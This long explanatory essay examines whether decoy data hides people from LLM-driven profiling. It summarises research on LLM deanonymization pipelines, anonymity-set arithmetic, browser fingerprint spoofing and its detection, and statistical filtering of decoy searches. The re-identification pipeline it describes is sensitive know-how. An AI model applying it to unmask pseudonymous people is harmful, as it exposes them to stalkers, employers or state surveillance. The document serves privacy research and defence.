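# Why decoy data often fails to hide people from AI profiling, and can make them stand out

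## How AI profiling works and what decoys are meant to do

Online profiling means collecting what people write and do on the internet and using it to work out who they are or what they are like. Advertisers do it to choose which ads to show, and data brokers do it to sell the results. Police forces, employers and stalkers also profile people. People who dislike this can post less, cut personal details out of what they post, or add false information. A false item that someone adds to their own data to mislead an observer is a decoy, which security writers also call chaff or noise.

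A human investigator needs hours to go through years of forum posts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much faster. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Daniel Paleka, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who studies how AI can unmask people, said that a model can search a person's online footprint for signs of nationality, location or employer in "five seconds" and for pennies. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest agents, which search the web by themselves, match professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Anyone thinking of planting decoys therefore has to ask whether false data still misleads models that can search so much so cheaply, or whether it mainly draws attention to the person who planted it.

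### What the adversary can succeed at

Suppose a nurse in Leeds posts on a discussion forum under an invented name. Over four years she mentions night shifts on a children's ward, an unreliable bus, a cello and a few dozen films, but never her real name. The adversary is anyone who collects those posts and tries to learn something from them, whether a company, a government or an ex-husband.

The adversary may only want to know her traits. From her shifts, bus and slang, a model can guess that she is a woman in her thirties who lives in Leeds on a nurse's salary. Researchers call this attribute inference. An advertiser or an insurer can act on the guess without knowing her name. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy risks from language models, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) list attribute inference among the models' malicious uses and warn that it can lead to the person being identified.

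Re-identification means linking the account to a named person, or to another account of the same person. The adversary uses traits only to find that link. Many people live in Leeds and many play the cello, but perhaps only one children's nurse there lists a youth orchestra on her LinkedIn page, which gives the adversary a name to attach to four years of posts.

Without guessing a trait or finding the owner's name, an adversary can also flag an account that stands out from the rest of the data. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) describes documents in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to watch "all social media activities" in the country in real time. The government has sought contractors to report daily on "negative references to ICE". The contractors may also build profiles of the people posting, including their locations and deleted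 messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026).

A decoy can help against one of these outcomes and hurt against another. If the nurse claims to have been born in 1971, she may throw off the guess about her age but do nothing to prevent a match on the ward and the cello. If she installs a program that sends random searches all day, she may make her interests harder to infer but also become one of the few people whose search log looks like that.

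### Two kinds of decoy

The invented birth year is a false detail, an untrue statement or hint about oneself in a profile or text. It can be direct, like a wrong city in a profile field, or indirect, like a complaint about the weather in a town where the writer does not live. The random searches are decoy activity, meaning automatic searches, clicks or page visits that software mixes in with a person's real ones. The best-known tools for this are TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends invented search queries in the background, and AdNauseam, which clicks on the ads it hides.

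Decoy activity is meant to blur a profile by burying real items among false ones, while a false detail is meant to lead the adversary to a wrong conclusion or make the right person look like a poor match. Kanary's *Poisoning the Well*, an August 2026 post, explains why the company began experimenting with decoys and misdirection. Kanary has sent data collectors more than five million removal requests, but collectors increasingly refuse them, some after reclassifying themselves as identity verification or fraud detection firms. Because Kanary sells privacy protection, its post is a good account of what people hope decoys will do but poor evidence that they work.

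### How a language model finds the person behind an account

Where a decoy might interfere depends on what the adversary does with the data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) gives the fullest description of a re-identification attack. Its adversary is an outsider who has public text and commercially available models but no access to IP addresses or a platform's internal records, and who treats what people write as true.

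Such an attack is hard to test because nobody can check the answer for a truly pseudonymous account. The researchers therefore gathered 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They used a language model to delete names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, which they left among about 89,000 active users of the forum. The attack then had to use each LinkedIn profile to find the same person's forum account, in four steps.

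A model first extracts details from a user's comments, submitted stories and bio and condenses them into a short biography. It also summarizes the LinkedIn page. To search for a match, an embedding model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and the program selects the 100 forum accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile. A cheap model then reasons over this shortlist and picks the most likely candidate or none, and a stronger model examines the chosen pair closely. To calibrate the results, the model gives each match a confidence score, and the adversary discards every match below a threshold.

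The paper illustrates the reasoning step with a made-up example about film fans. The target gave a film 7 out of 10 and loved one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave it 8 and praised the visuals, while another gave it 6 and praised the same actor in the same scene. Both ratings are one point off, but the model picks the second candidate because praise for the same actor in the same scene is unlikely to be a coincidence. The model gives rare agreements a lot of weight and small disagreements little, so a decoy that produces only a small disagreement is unlikely to prevent a match.

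Researchers measure the attack by its precision, the share of the adversary's guesses that are right, and its recall, the share of findable people whom the adversary correctly finds. Raising the confidence threshold makes the guesses more reliable but leaves more people unidentified, so researchers report recall at a fixed precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
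|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search without reasoning | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack identified about 445 of the 987 people (45%) and named only four or five wrongly. In a passage on pool size, Lermen and colleagues also report 33.0% for the same pool and precision, without explaining the difference. Either figure is hundreds of times the older method's. Most of the gain at this strict threshold comes from the reasoning step, because embedding search is good at producing a shortlist but poor at determining whether its top candidate is right.

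The older method adapts a well-known 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. It records each person as a list of 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. It scores any two profiles by dividing the total weight of the attributes they share by the total weight of all the attributes that appear in either, with rare attributes weighing more. A false attribute lowers the true match's score a little. It also lowers the scores of others who lack the attribute and raises the scores of those who have it. The decoy disrupts the matching most when one of those who have it also resembles the target in other ways.

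A larger pool of candidates makes people harder to identify, but the effect grows slowly. At 90% precision, the full attack found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Embedding search alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6% over the same range. In a straight-line fit to the results, the full attack loses about nine percentage points for every tenfold growth in the pool. As a rough extrapolation, it would still find about 45% of people among a million candidates.

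The amount a person shares matters much more. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in smaller specialist ones, treated the two sets of posts as if they came from separate accounts, and gave the attack only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had discussed just one film in both places, 8.4% for two to four films, 23.2% for five to nine, and 48.1% for ten or more, though only 241 users were in that last group. Overlap drives the result, and a nurse who invents an opinion about a film she has never seen neither increases nor reduces the overlap between her accounts.

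### Where a decoy might get in

The study did not test decoys, but its instructions to the models allow some guesses about how one would fare. A further experiment tried to reconnect the earlier and later halves of Reddit users' histories. One model dropped every comment that repeated something already known about the writer, and a second summarised what remained, with instructions to keep distinctive, lasting traits and skip one-time mentions. The first filter keeps a user's first post in a city's forum and drops the later ones, so a single false post in the Portland forum would probably reach the summary stage looking much like a city the user had mentioned for years. An adversary who filters carelessly may therefore delete the repetition that could have shown which city was false.

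Contradictions can also count against a match. The researchers used web-searching agents to try to identify 33 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agents named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two of the names because the transcripts conflicted with the academics' profiles. People who plant false details hope to cause this kind of rejection.

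Lermen and colleagues warn that their subjects were probably easier to find than typical pseudonymous users, since somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity. Consistent with this, agents with web access identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, but only 25% of 36 people from a Reddit careers forum, whose comments were often generic once identifiers were removed. In the main experiment, every LinkedIn profile also had a true match in the pool, which makes the attack look more effective. When the researchers varied this on the split Reddit histories, the attack still reached about 9% recall at 90% precision with only one person in 10,000 having a match.

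The researchers argue that precision, unlike recall, should carry over to the real world, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about the average profile than about those in the study. That seems right for honest profiles. But people who plant false details are trying to cause more wrong guesses, and the study doesn't show whether this works. Lermen's advice to users in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a plain-language summary of the work, covers only how much they reveal, because each specific fact, such as a city, a job or a niche hobby, narrows down who the writer could be.

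Two other studies come a little closer. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) concerns an adversary who holds anonymous chatbot conversations and tries to tell which ones share an author. One defence searches for text to insert into a conversation that will change how the adversary's embedding model represents its topic. This disrupted the grouping of conversations more than any other defence compared, but it did not meaningfully change how often the attack traced conversations to their authors. However, the inserted text was designed to mislead the embedding model and did not tell a false story about a person's life.

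In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few of one user's Netflix ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that user. Half of the scores were off by one star, and the dates were shifted by up to three weeks. Given only two films, GPT-5 chose correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, below the older method. Given eight films, both models scored above 97%. The errors were small and random, and the film titles were always true, so this was an easier test than deliberate deception would be.

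### The argument that decoys backfire

Sceptics argue that decoys can leave a person worse off, not just fail to help. Their argument has four premises.

1. The decoy user belongs to a small crowd. The people who could equally well have produced what the adversary sees are a person's anonymity set, and few people plant decoys. If the decoys leave a recognisable pattern, the set shrinks to those few. The charge that decoys do harm depends on this premise; without it they might be useless, but they would not draw attention.
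2. The adversary can filter the decoys out, by separating them from the genuine items or by cancelling their effect on the profile. Random searches may lack the rhythm and the follow-up of real curiosity, and an invented birth year may clash with a remark about school.
3. The true details still match. Even an adversary who cannot tell which details are false may find enough true ones to single out the person, since the ward, the cello and the films stay where they are when the nurse lies about her age. If this holds, the adversary does not need to filter anything.
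4. The adversary can adapt later. Once posts and logs are in somebody else's hands, their author cannot revise the decoys in them, while the adversary can return with a better model, or with the knowledge that decoys are present.

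## Anonymity sets: how a privacy tool can shrink the crowd

The sceptics' first premise is that decoy users belong to a small crowd. Testing it means counting the people somebody is hiding among and working out how far that number falls when an adversary learns one more fact.

### Counting the crowd

An anonymity set is the crowd in which a person hides. Dingledine and Mathewson explain the idea in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006) using networks such as Tor, which they helped to build. Tor passes a user's traffic through several independently run servers, so that no single server knows the whole route. If someone watching the network can see that Alice, Bob and Carol all use it, but not which of them is talking to Dave, the anonymity set has three members.

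A bare count treats every member as equally likely, which an adversary seldom does. Dingledine and Mathewson point out that Alice is worse off if the attacker is 98% suspicious of her and 1% suspicious of each of the others than if he suspects all three equally, though the set has three members either way. Serjantov and Danezis (2002), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed a measure that takes these probabilities into account, the entropy of the attacker's suspicions:

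H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the attacker assigns to the first person, p₂ to the second, and so on. H is measured in bits and is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers the attacker still needs to identify one person. The value 2^H is the size of a crowd of equally likely suspects that would hide Alice just as well. Three equally likely suspects give 1.58 bits and a crowd of three. The lopsided case gives 0.16 bits and a crowd of about 1.1 people.

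Serjantov and Danezis studied mixes, servers that collect messages from many senders and forward them in shuffled order. A threshold mix waits for a set number of messages, then sends them all. A pool mix holds a few back at random in each round, so a message that leaves today could in principle have arrived weeks ago, and the anonymity set includes almost everyone who has ever used the server. Most of them are very unlikely to be the sender. Entropy gives these people almost no weight, which allowed a comparison of the two designs.

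Entropy can make a person seem well hidden when they are not. Suppose an adversary is 50% sure that the nurse wrote the posts and spreads the other 50% evenly over about a million strangers. H comes to 11 bits, the same as for a crowd of 2,048 equally likely suspects, yet a 50% chance that it was her may be all that an ex-husband needs. The largest single probability is a better measure of the risk from an adversary like him.

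### What a rare tool costs its user

Suppose the nurse instead lives in a city of 8 million, where 1 person in 1,000 plays the cello. An adversary who knows her city and that she plays the cello has 8,000 candidates. Now suppose she also runs a decoy tool that 1 person in 10,000 uses, and the adversary can detect it. The tool has 800 users in the city, and on average 0.8 of them play the cello.

The same calculation can be done by adding bits of identifying information. Singling out one person among 8 million takes 22.9 bits. The cello provides 10.0 bits and the tool 13.3, for a total of 23.3, slightly more than needed.

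Because the nurse certainly exists, 0.8 is the expected number of *other* cellists with the tool. There is a 45% chance that she is the only one. An adversary who picks at random among everyone who fits will be right about 69% of the time, compared with once in 8,000 tries before she installed the tool. To do this, the adversary must be able to look up who plays the cello and who runs the tool. A search company might be able to identify the tool's users, but a stranger reading her forum posts could not.

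More generally, a visible tool used by a share *s* of people reveals log₂(1/*s*) bits of identifying information about each user, so it improves their privacy only if it hides more than that. Even if this tool had completely hidden that the nurse plays the cello, she would have gone from being one of 8,000 cellists to one of 800 tool users. Decoy searches do not hide it, because her real searches for cello strings stay in the log with the invented ones.

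These calculations assume that cellists are as likely as other people to run the tool. If they aren't, the estimate should use the share of cellists who run it. If the detail were a job in computer security instead of the cello, and 1 in 100 people in that job ran the tool, 80 people would remain. If it were a job in which only 1 in 100,000 people ran the tool, the expected number of others would fall to 0.08, and the tool user would be alone 92% of the time. People who install decoy tools are probably not a random sample of the city, so an estimate that multiplies population averages can be far too high or too low.

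### What websites can see

A privacy tool's rarity helps the adversary only if the adversary can detect the tool's use. Researchers have studied such detection most thoroughly in web browsers, where the adversary is a website or an advertising company and no language model is involved.

A website can ask a visitor's browser for its version, screen size, time zone, fonts and other settings. The combination, known as a browser fingerprint, is often rare enough for the site to recognise the same browser later, even if the user has deleted their cookies, the small files that sites store to track visitors. Eckersley, in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers at a test site run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Of these browsers, 83.6% had a fingerprint that no other browser in the sample shared.

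Eckersley's data also show that bits can't simply be added together when facts overlap. Alone, the list of plugins carried 15.4 bits on average, the fonts 13.9, and the user agent, a line of text in which the browser names itself and its operating system, 10.0. The averages for all eight measurements sum to almost 56 bits, but Eckersley put the whole fingerprint at a minimum of 18.1. The gap exists partly because a sample of that size cannot register more than 18.8 bits, and partly because the measurements overlap. For example, knowing somebody's operating system already tells you a lot about which fonts they have.

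A combination of common traits can also make a user stand out. In 2010 iPhones did not support Flash, a plugin for video and animation, yet 378 browsers in the sample had Flash installed and a user agent identifying them as iPhones. Many people had an iPhone and many had Flash, but only someone with a forged user agent could appear to have both.

Eckersley called it a paradox that a step taken to avoid fingerprinting can make someone easier to identify, unless many others take it too. All seven users of Browzar, a browser advertised as private, had unique fingerprints. A few people's user agents contained the name of a privacy program, "Privoxy". Those user agents alone carried an average of 15.5 bits of identifying information, which makes them about as rare as 1 browser in 46,000. Browsers that blocked Flash averaged 18.7 bits.

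That last figure supports a weaker claim than the sceptics make. Browsers with Flash or Java averaged at least 18.8 bits, so people who blocked Flash were about as identifiable as people who didn't. Blocking it seems to have been useless rather than harmful. It could not have done much harm in this sample, because most visitors were already unique.

Eckersley acknowledged that his participants were also unusually interested in privacy. *FP-Scanner* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 33.6% of fingerprints in a later collection of more than two million were unique. Princeton CITP's *Against privacy defeatism* argues that people widely misinterpreted a landmark fingerprinting result, and that this deterred developers from building defences. The lower figure is good news for ordinary users, but it also makes Eckersley's paradox matter more, because if two-thirds of people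 share a fingerprint with somebody, a conspicuous privacy tool could make them easier to single out.

### Catching a browser in a lie

Some privacy tools block a site's requests for information about the browser, and others return false information, which is the closest thing to decoy data in this literature. Vastel and colleagues built a program, FP-Scanner, to test whether a site could detect the false information by looking for contradictions.

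If someone on a Linux computer installs an extension that changes the user agent to Windows, the graphics software still reports a Linux driver, and the installed fonts are still ones that come with Linux. A more careful extension, Random Agent Spoofer, uses complete profiles copied from real browsers, so that the browser's name, platform and screen size agree. It passed the simple checks, but some of its profiles imitated phones without a working accelerometer, the sensor that detects movement. The nurse has a similar problem when she changes her birth year but forgets to change her school days to match.

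The researchers tested 147 fingerprints, 137 of which came from browsers running one of seven kinds of protection. FP-Scanner correctly classified every one as altered or genuine. A commercial fingerprinting script and a popular open-source one, both of which included some consistency checks, classified 45% correctly. Where a tool had disguised the browser or operating system, FP-Scanner could also identify the true browser and operating system families, though it often got the version wrong. Only ten of the fingerprints were genuine, far too few to estimate how often FP-Scanner would flag an unaltered browser as altered.

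Vastel and colleagues argue that detecting a privacy tool does not always make its users easier to track. FP-Scanner detected both Firefox's built-in fingerprinting protection and Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. But millions of people used these tools, which removed or standardised enough details to outweigh what their presence revealed. Random Agent Spoofer, with 160,000 downloads, probably did not hide enough to make up for being detectable. It did not alter the canvas, a hidden picture that a site asks the browser to draw because computers render it slightly differently. A site could therefore track visitors by combining the canvas with their recovered browser and operating system and the fact that they ran Random Agent Spoofer.

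Canvas Defender, an extension with about 26,000 downloads, did worse by falsifying the canvas. It shifted the picture's colours by four random numbers, one each for red, green, blue and transparency, and by default it kept the same four until the user asked for new ones. With about 2.56 million possible combinations and some 21,000 users on Chrome, the chance that any given user shared their combination with another was about 0.8%, so the numbers gave most users a nearly unique identifier. (Vastel and colleagues present the 0.8% as the chance that any two of the 21,000 coincide, but among so many people some pair almost certainly would.)

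The same could happen with false details that people write about themselves. If the nurse uses the same invented birth year and home town on two accounts, she gives the adversary a match that her true details might not have provided.

### How much the size of the crowd matters

Popular and unpopular privacy tools also differ in what they do, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of popularity. *Evaluating Anti-Fingerprinting Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Datta, Lu and Tschantz, 2019) avoids this problem by simulating tools with different numbers of users. The researchers ran browsers with and without each tool to learn which details it masked, then applied the same masks to real fingerprints from a public collection. To imitate a tool with 265 users, they drew 265 fingerprints at random, masked them and counted how many were still unique. They repeated this 100 times.

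Two Firefox extensions, TotalSpoof and Blend In, altered the same twelve details. Among users of the same tool, 88.9% of TotalSpoof's 265 users were unique, compared with 77.7% of Blend In's 858 users. Because both extensions alter the same details, the difference comes entirely from the number of users. The simulation assumes that the adversary can tell who uses the tool, which is reasonable for these two because FP-Scanner easily detected similar extensions.

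Datta and colleagues also found that some tools accidentally revealed that they were in use. HideMyFootprint sent a header that ordinary browsers do not. Brave presented itself as Chrome but reported its language and plugins differently, so Brave users could stand out from Chrome users. The researchers told Brave's developers, who acknowledged the problem.

Mistakes like these are fixable. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024, revised 2025) describes rules for catching bots that pose as people by finding contradictions in what their browsers report. The rules rarely flagged Brave, whose changes now agreed with the rest of its fingerprint, and had no effect on two browser extensions with a combined total of over 80 million Chrome users. A tool can evidently falsify or hide some details without standing out, at least to this detector, if its developers keep the remaining details consistent and leave alone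 the ones that bots usually forge.

None of these experiments tested decoy activity. Datta and colleagues left out AdNauseam because it tries to make tracking pointless rather than prevent it. The experiments do show that false items can be exposed when they contradict true ones, and that the damage then depends on how many other people produce the same contradiction. Decoy activity has a further problem because, unlike a forged user agent, it comes from software that searches and clicks by itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, notes that sites use fingerprinting to separate real users from bots and from attackers who commit ad fraud.

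The premise is much weaker for a language model that reads only forum posts. The posts don't show which browser extensions their author has installed, and a false birth year looks like any other until something contradicts it. People who lie about their age online may well be a large crowd. The danger starts when a model detects the contradiction, and in one experiment an AI agent reported a volunteer's obfuscation.

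### Flagged or identified

The browser evidence is mostly about flagging people and recognising when the same anonymous browser returns. Flagging sets people's data apart without necessarily naming them.

Being flagged can itself harm users. Vastel and colleagues warn that sites could refuse access or serve altered content to people with detectable protections, and note that many sites already turn away people who block ads or use Tor. *FP-Inconsistent* suggests giving suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, so that its rare mistakes delay real users without locking them out.

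A flag can also lead to someone being identified. *SoK* describes how a website may compare an anonymous visitor's fingerprint with those of people who have logged in. A match identifies the visitor, even if they deleted their cookies or opened a private window, and a rare privacy tool makes the match more certain.

If the nurse is logged in to her search engine, though, the company already knows whose searches they are. It may notice that she is one of very few people running TrackMeNot, which she may not like, but the size of the crowd doesn't affect whether the company can identify her. Crowd size matters only if the company passes the log on without her name, or if she searches while logged out.

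In a well-known case of a privacy tool leading investigators to its user, someone emailed bomb threats to people at Harvard University in December 2013, and the university evacuated several buildings during exams. According to *Anonymity is Hard* (2013), the sender had reached a throwaway email service through Tor, and the FBI caught him because he had connected to Tor over Harvard's own wireless network. WBUR (2013) also reported the finding about the wireless network, which came from an FBI affidavit. Slate (2013) presumed that the addresses in the email headers had pointed to the servers where traffic leaves Tor, which are publicly listed.

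The affidavit states that Harvard could determine that the suspect had used Tor on its network in the hours before the emails arrived. People often retell the case as a story about how few students used Tor that morning, but as *Anonymity is Hard* points out, the affidavit does not explain how the investigators used the logs. Their reasoning is easy to reconstruct, though. Tor had a huge number of users worldwide, but someone who emails bomb threats to Harvard during exams is probably at Harvard, and the university could see which people on its network were connecting to Tor. So the crowd that mattered was the Tor users on one campus over a few hours. The size of an anonymity set depends on what the adversary can see, so users may learn very little about it from a tool's total number of users.

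The investigators also knew that the person they wanted had used Tor, which most adversaries would not know. How much a flag should raise suspicion depends on how common the tool is among the people the adversary is looking for, compared with everyone else. At Harvard that ratio was enormous. Now suppose the police in the nurse's city are looking for one offender among 8 million people, and that offenders are 20 times as likely as others to run her decoy tool. The chance that a given user of the tool is the offender rises from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 400,000, which is almost worthless as evidence. But the tool has only 800 users in the city, so the police could question all of them, and nearly all would be innocent.

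The Harvard case involved no decoys, because Tor hides where traffic goes without adding false data. The case still shows that an observer in the right place can notice that someone is using a privacy tool, even when the tool works as intended. That observer is the search engine for decoy searches and the advertising network for decoy clicks.

### Would wider adoption help?

People who favour decoys can argue that a small crowd is a temporary problem, because every new user makes the tool less conspicuous. The arithmetic in the city example partly supports this argument.

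| Share of the city running the tool | Users | Bits that using it reveals | Cellists among the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 13.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 80,000 | 6.6 | 80 |
| 1 in 10 | 800,000 | 3.3 | 800 |
| Everyone | 8 million | 0 | 8,000 |

The tool needs 100 times as many users as it has to hide the nurse among roughly 80 cellists, and even then she is far easier to find than if the tool didn't exist. Universal adoption would at best return her to the 8,000 people she started with, because using the tool would no longer set her apart, though playing the cello still would. If the adversary also knows a second, independent detail that is true of 1 person in 1,000, at most about eight people are left, however many others install the tool.

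Datta and colleagues found the same limit when they used real fingerprints to simulate everyone adopting each tool. In their sample of 6,516 Firefox browsers, 87.5% were unique with no protection. If all of them had used TotalSpoof or Blend In, 74.7% would still have been unique, because both extensions left so many details unchanged. Universal adoption of Tor Browser would have helped far more, leaving only 1.0% unique, because it hides much more and makes its users look alike by design.

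The new users also have to look like the old ones. Dingledine and Mathewson warn that if one user's software behaves quite differently from another's, an attacker can treat them as though they were on separate networks. In their example, an older anonymous email system let users choose their encryption method and how much padding disguised the length of their messages. People who made unusual choices stood out and got little privacy. Likewise, if a decoy tool has ten equally popular settings that an observer can tell apart, each user is hidden among only a tenth of the tool's users. Vastel and colleagues recommend that everyone who uses a protection adopt the same strategy, and they prefer a widely used tool that changes few details to a little-used one that changes many.

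A new privacy system has few users and so offers little privacy, which gives people little reason to join. Dingledine and Mathewson think people with low security needs can get it started by joining first, such as hobbyists who only have to worry about attackers too weak to find out who uses the system. This reverses the usual order for security products, which the most security-conscious people tend to adopt first. If a decoy tool is visible, someone hiding from a violent ex-partner who has the skills to detect it should be among the last to install it.

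Who else joins matters too. In Dingledine and Mathewson's example, adding a thousand Communists to a network with one user makes that user anonymous, but everybody thinks the user is a Communist, while adding a thousand random citizens makes the user hard to profile. Organisations that set up private networks have the same problem. In the Tor Project's slides *Online Anonymity with Tor* (2009), an observer concludes that one visitor is "somebody at AliceCorp" and another is "one of the 25 users on AliceNet". If decoy tools mainly attracted people with something to hide from the police, a growing crowd could make each user harder to single out but more suspect.

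A browser company can keep early adopters of a privacy protection from standing out by changing all its users' browsers at once. Pete Snyder of Brave made this argument on a web standards mailing list in 2019, when a discussion turned to research showing that many privacy tools make their users more identifiable. He wrote that if the change went into the standard and browsers adopted it, nobody would end up in an unexpectedly small anonymity set, because all of a browser's users would get the change together.

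Reporting the same value for every user works well for a browser setting such as the list of fonts, but it would be much harder to do with false details about a person's life. If a company gave every user the same invented birthday and home town, adversaries would learn to ignore them. If it gave each user different ones and kept them fixed, those details would identify the user as a serial number does.

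## Telling decoys from real data: the reasoning behind filtering

An adversary who notices that someone uses decoys has so far learned only about their software. The sceptics' second premise is that the adversary can then filter the decoys out, either by separating real items from decoys or by subtracting the decoys' effect from the totals. Both methods use simple probability. In most of this work, the adversary is a search company with a complete log of someone's queries, and none of it tests a language model.

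### What makes a decoy indistinguishable

Suppose the nurse installs a tool that sends nine decoy searches for each real one. Before the search company examines a query in her log, the odds that it is real are 1 to 9. The decoys hide her real searches only to the extent that those odds stay the same after the company examines the query's wording, subject and timing.

Bayes' rule gives the size of any change:

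odds after looking = odds before looking × (share of real queries with the feature ÷ share of decoys with the feature)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose 30% of the nurse's real queries follow up an earlier one, and only 3% of the decoys do. The ratio is 10, so the odds that a follow-up query is real are 10 to 9, or 53%. If a second, independent clue also has a ratio of 10, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or 92%. A feature that is equally common in real queries and decoys has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

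*Web Privacy* (Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a formal test. It models a tool that sends N different queries at once, one of them real, so timing doesn't reveal which. The adversary knows how the tool works, knows the user's habits and has unlimited computing power, but can only watch. The paper measures indistinguishability by the best such adversary's chance of picking out the real query. That chance can't be lower than 1/N, because the adversary can always guess at random.

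Because this adversary knows the user's habits, a decoy has to fit them. A search for fly-fishing rods is natural in general but unlikely from the nurse.

Houssiau and colleagues prove that a tool cannot hide the subject of a query any better than it hides the query itself. It can, however, hide the query without hiding the subject. If a tool surrounds "Hiking in Sardinia" with misspelled copies of the same phrase, an adversary cannot tell which one the user typed but still learns what the user wanted. Spreading the decoys over many subjects solves this problem, but an adversary who learns from another source that the user is planning a European holiday may then find that only one of the queries fits.

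The researchers prove that these two weaknesses trade off. Even with perfect indistinguishability, the product of two probabilities is at least 1/N for a block of N queries. The first is the adversary's chance of guessing the subject, and the second is the chance that an adversary who already knows the subject picks the exact query. In a block of ten, a tool that keeps the first at its minimum of 10% leaves the second at 100%, and a tool that balances them can get each no lower than about 32%. The designs they simulated on a million artificial queries did much worse than this limit.

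### Sorting the items one by one

Suppose the nurse's log contains 100 real queries and 900 decoys, and the search company has a filter that keeps, as illustrative figures, 90% of real queries and 2% of decoys. That leaves 90 real queries and 18 decoys, so 83% of the remaining queries are real, compared with 10% before. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 2 = 45, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 1, or 83%.

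The filter's mistakes protect the nurse. In *Chaff-based profile obfuscation*, a doctoral thesis on decoy tools, Balsa (2019) measures them in two ways. Deniability is the share of the kept queries that are really decoys, here 18 of 108, or 17%. Undetectability is the share of real queries that the filter throws away, here 10%. Deniability helps the nurse only if somebody confronts her with a query and she can dispute it, which might happen in court but will never happen with an advertiser. Undetectability helps her only if the adversary filters, since a company that takes the whole log at face value discards no real queries.

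Sending more decoys weakens the filter. With 9,900 decoys instead of 900, the same filter would keep 198 of them alongside the 90 real queries, so only 31% of what remained would be real. But the user would have to send 99 false searches for each real one, and Balsa points out that a search engine can tolerate a low rate of decoys but respond to a high rate with CAPTCHAs or a ban. Users would then tend to choose low rates, which protect them least.

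### Cancelling decoys without finding any

Now suppose that the decoys are so good that no filter can sort them. The search company can still work out the nurse's interests if it knows roughly how many decoys the tool sends and what they are about. Let *r* be the share of her log that consists of decoys, *u* the share of decoys that concern a given subject, and *q* the share of her real queries that concern it. The share of the whole log on that subject is then

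observed = (1 − r)·q + r·u

and the company can rearrange this to find the real interest:

q = (observed − r·u) ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose 90% of the log is decoys, and 1% of decoys and 30% of the nurse's real searches are about the cello. Decoys alone would make cello searches 0.9% of the log, but her real searches raise that to 3.9%. The company can subtract 0.9 from 3.9 and divide by 0.1, the share of the log that is real, to recover the 30% without identifying any decoys.

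The gap between 0.9% and 3.9% could be chance with only a few queries, but not with thousands. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the number of queries grows, assuming each query is an independent draw.

| Queries in the log | Real queries among them | Cello queries expected from decoys alone | Cello queries expected with her real interest | Estimate of her interest (± one standard error) |
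|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30% ± 19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 39 | 30% ± 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 390 | 30% ± 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 3,900 | 30% ± 0.6 |

If the nurse had sent the same 1,000 real queries without decoys, an estimate of her lasting interest in the cello would have been uncertain by about 1.4 points. Adding 9,000 decoys raises the uncertainty only to 1.9 points, so they give her very little protection for the amount of traffic they add.

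Cancelling out the decoys also makes individual queries easier to sort. Once the company knows that 30% of the nurse's real searches concern the cello, it can infer that about 77% of the cello queries in the log are real (3 of every 3.9), even though each one looks exactly like a decoy. Pollsters use the same subtraction in randomised response, a survey method that adds chance to people's answers so that only the group's average can be recovered. Each person in such a survey gives one answer, but a search log holds thousands of queries from one person, so the company recovers the nurse's own average.

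### Looking average to an adversary who knows the method

*Optimized query forgery for private information retrieval* (Rebollo Monedero and Forné Muñoz, 2010) presents a method for choosing the decoys that reduce privacy risk most when the user can send only a limited number. It measures risk as the divergence between the user's apparent mix of queries and the general population's, which is zero when the two are identical. The method therefore adds decoys on the subjects the user searches for least, relative to the average person, until their relative share matches that of the next-lowest subjects.

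Balsa illustrates the method with a user whose queries fall into five subjects. The last column shows the same method with a smaller supply of decoys.

| Subject | Population | User's real queries | What the user appears to search for, with 50% decoys | The same, with 20% decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 15% | 30% | 25.7% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25.7% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8.6% |
| D | 20% | 30% | 20% | 24% |
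| E | 10% | 20% | 10% | 16% |

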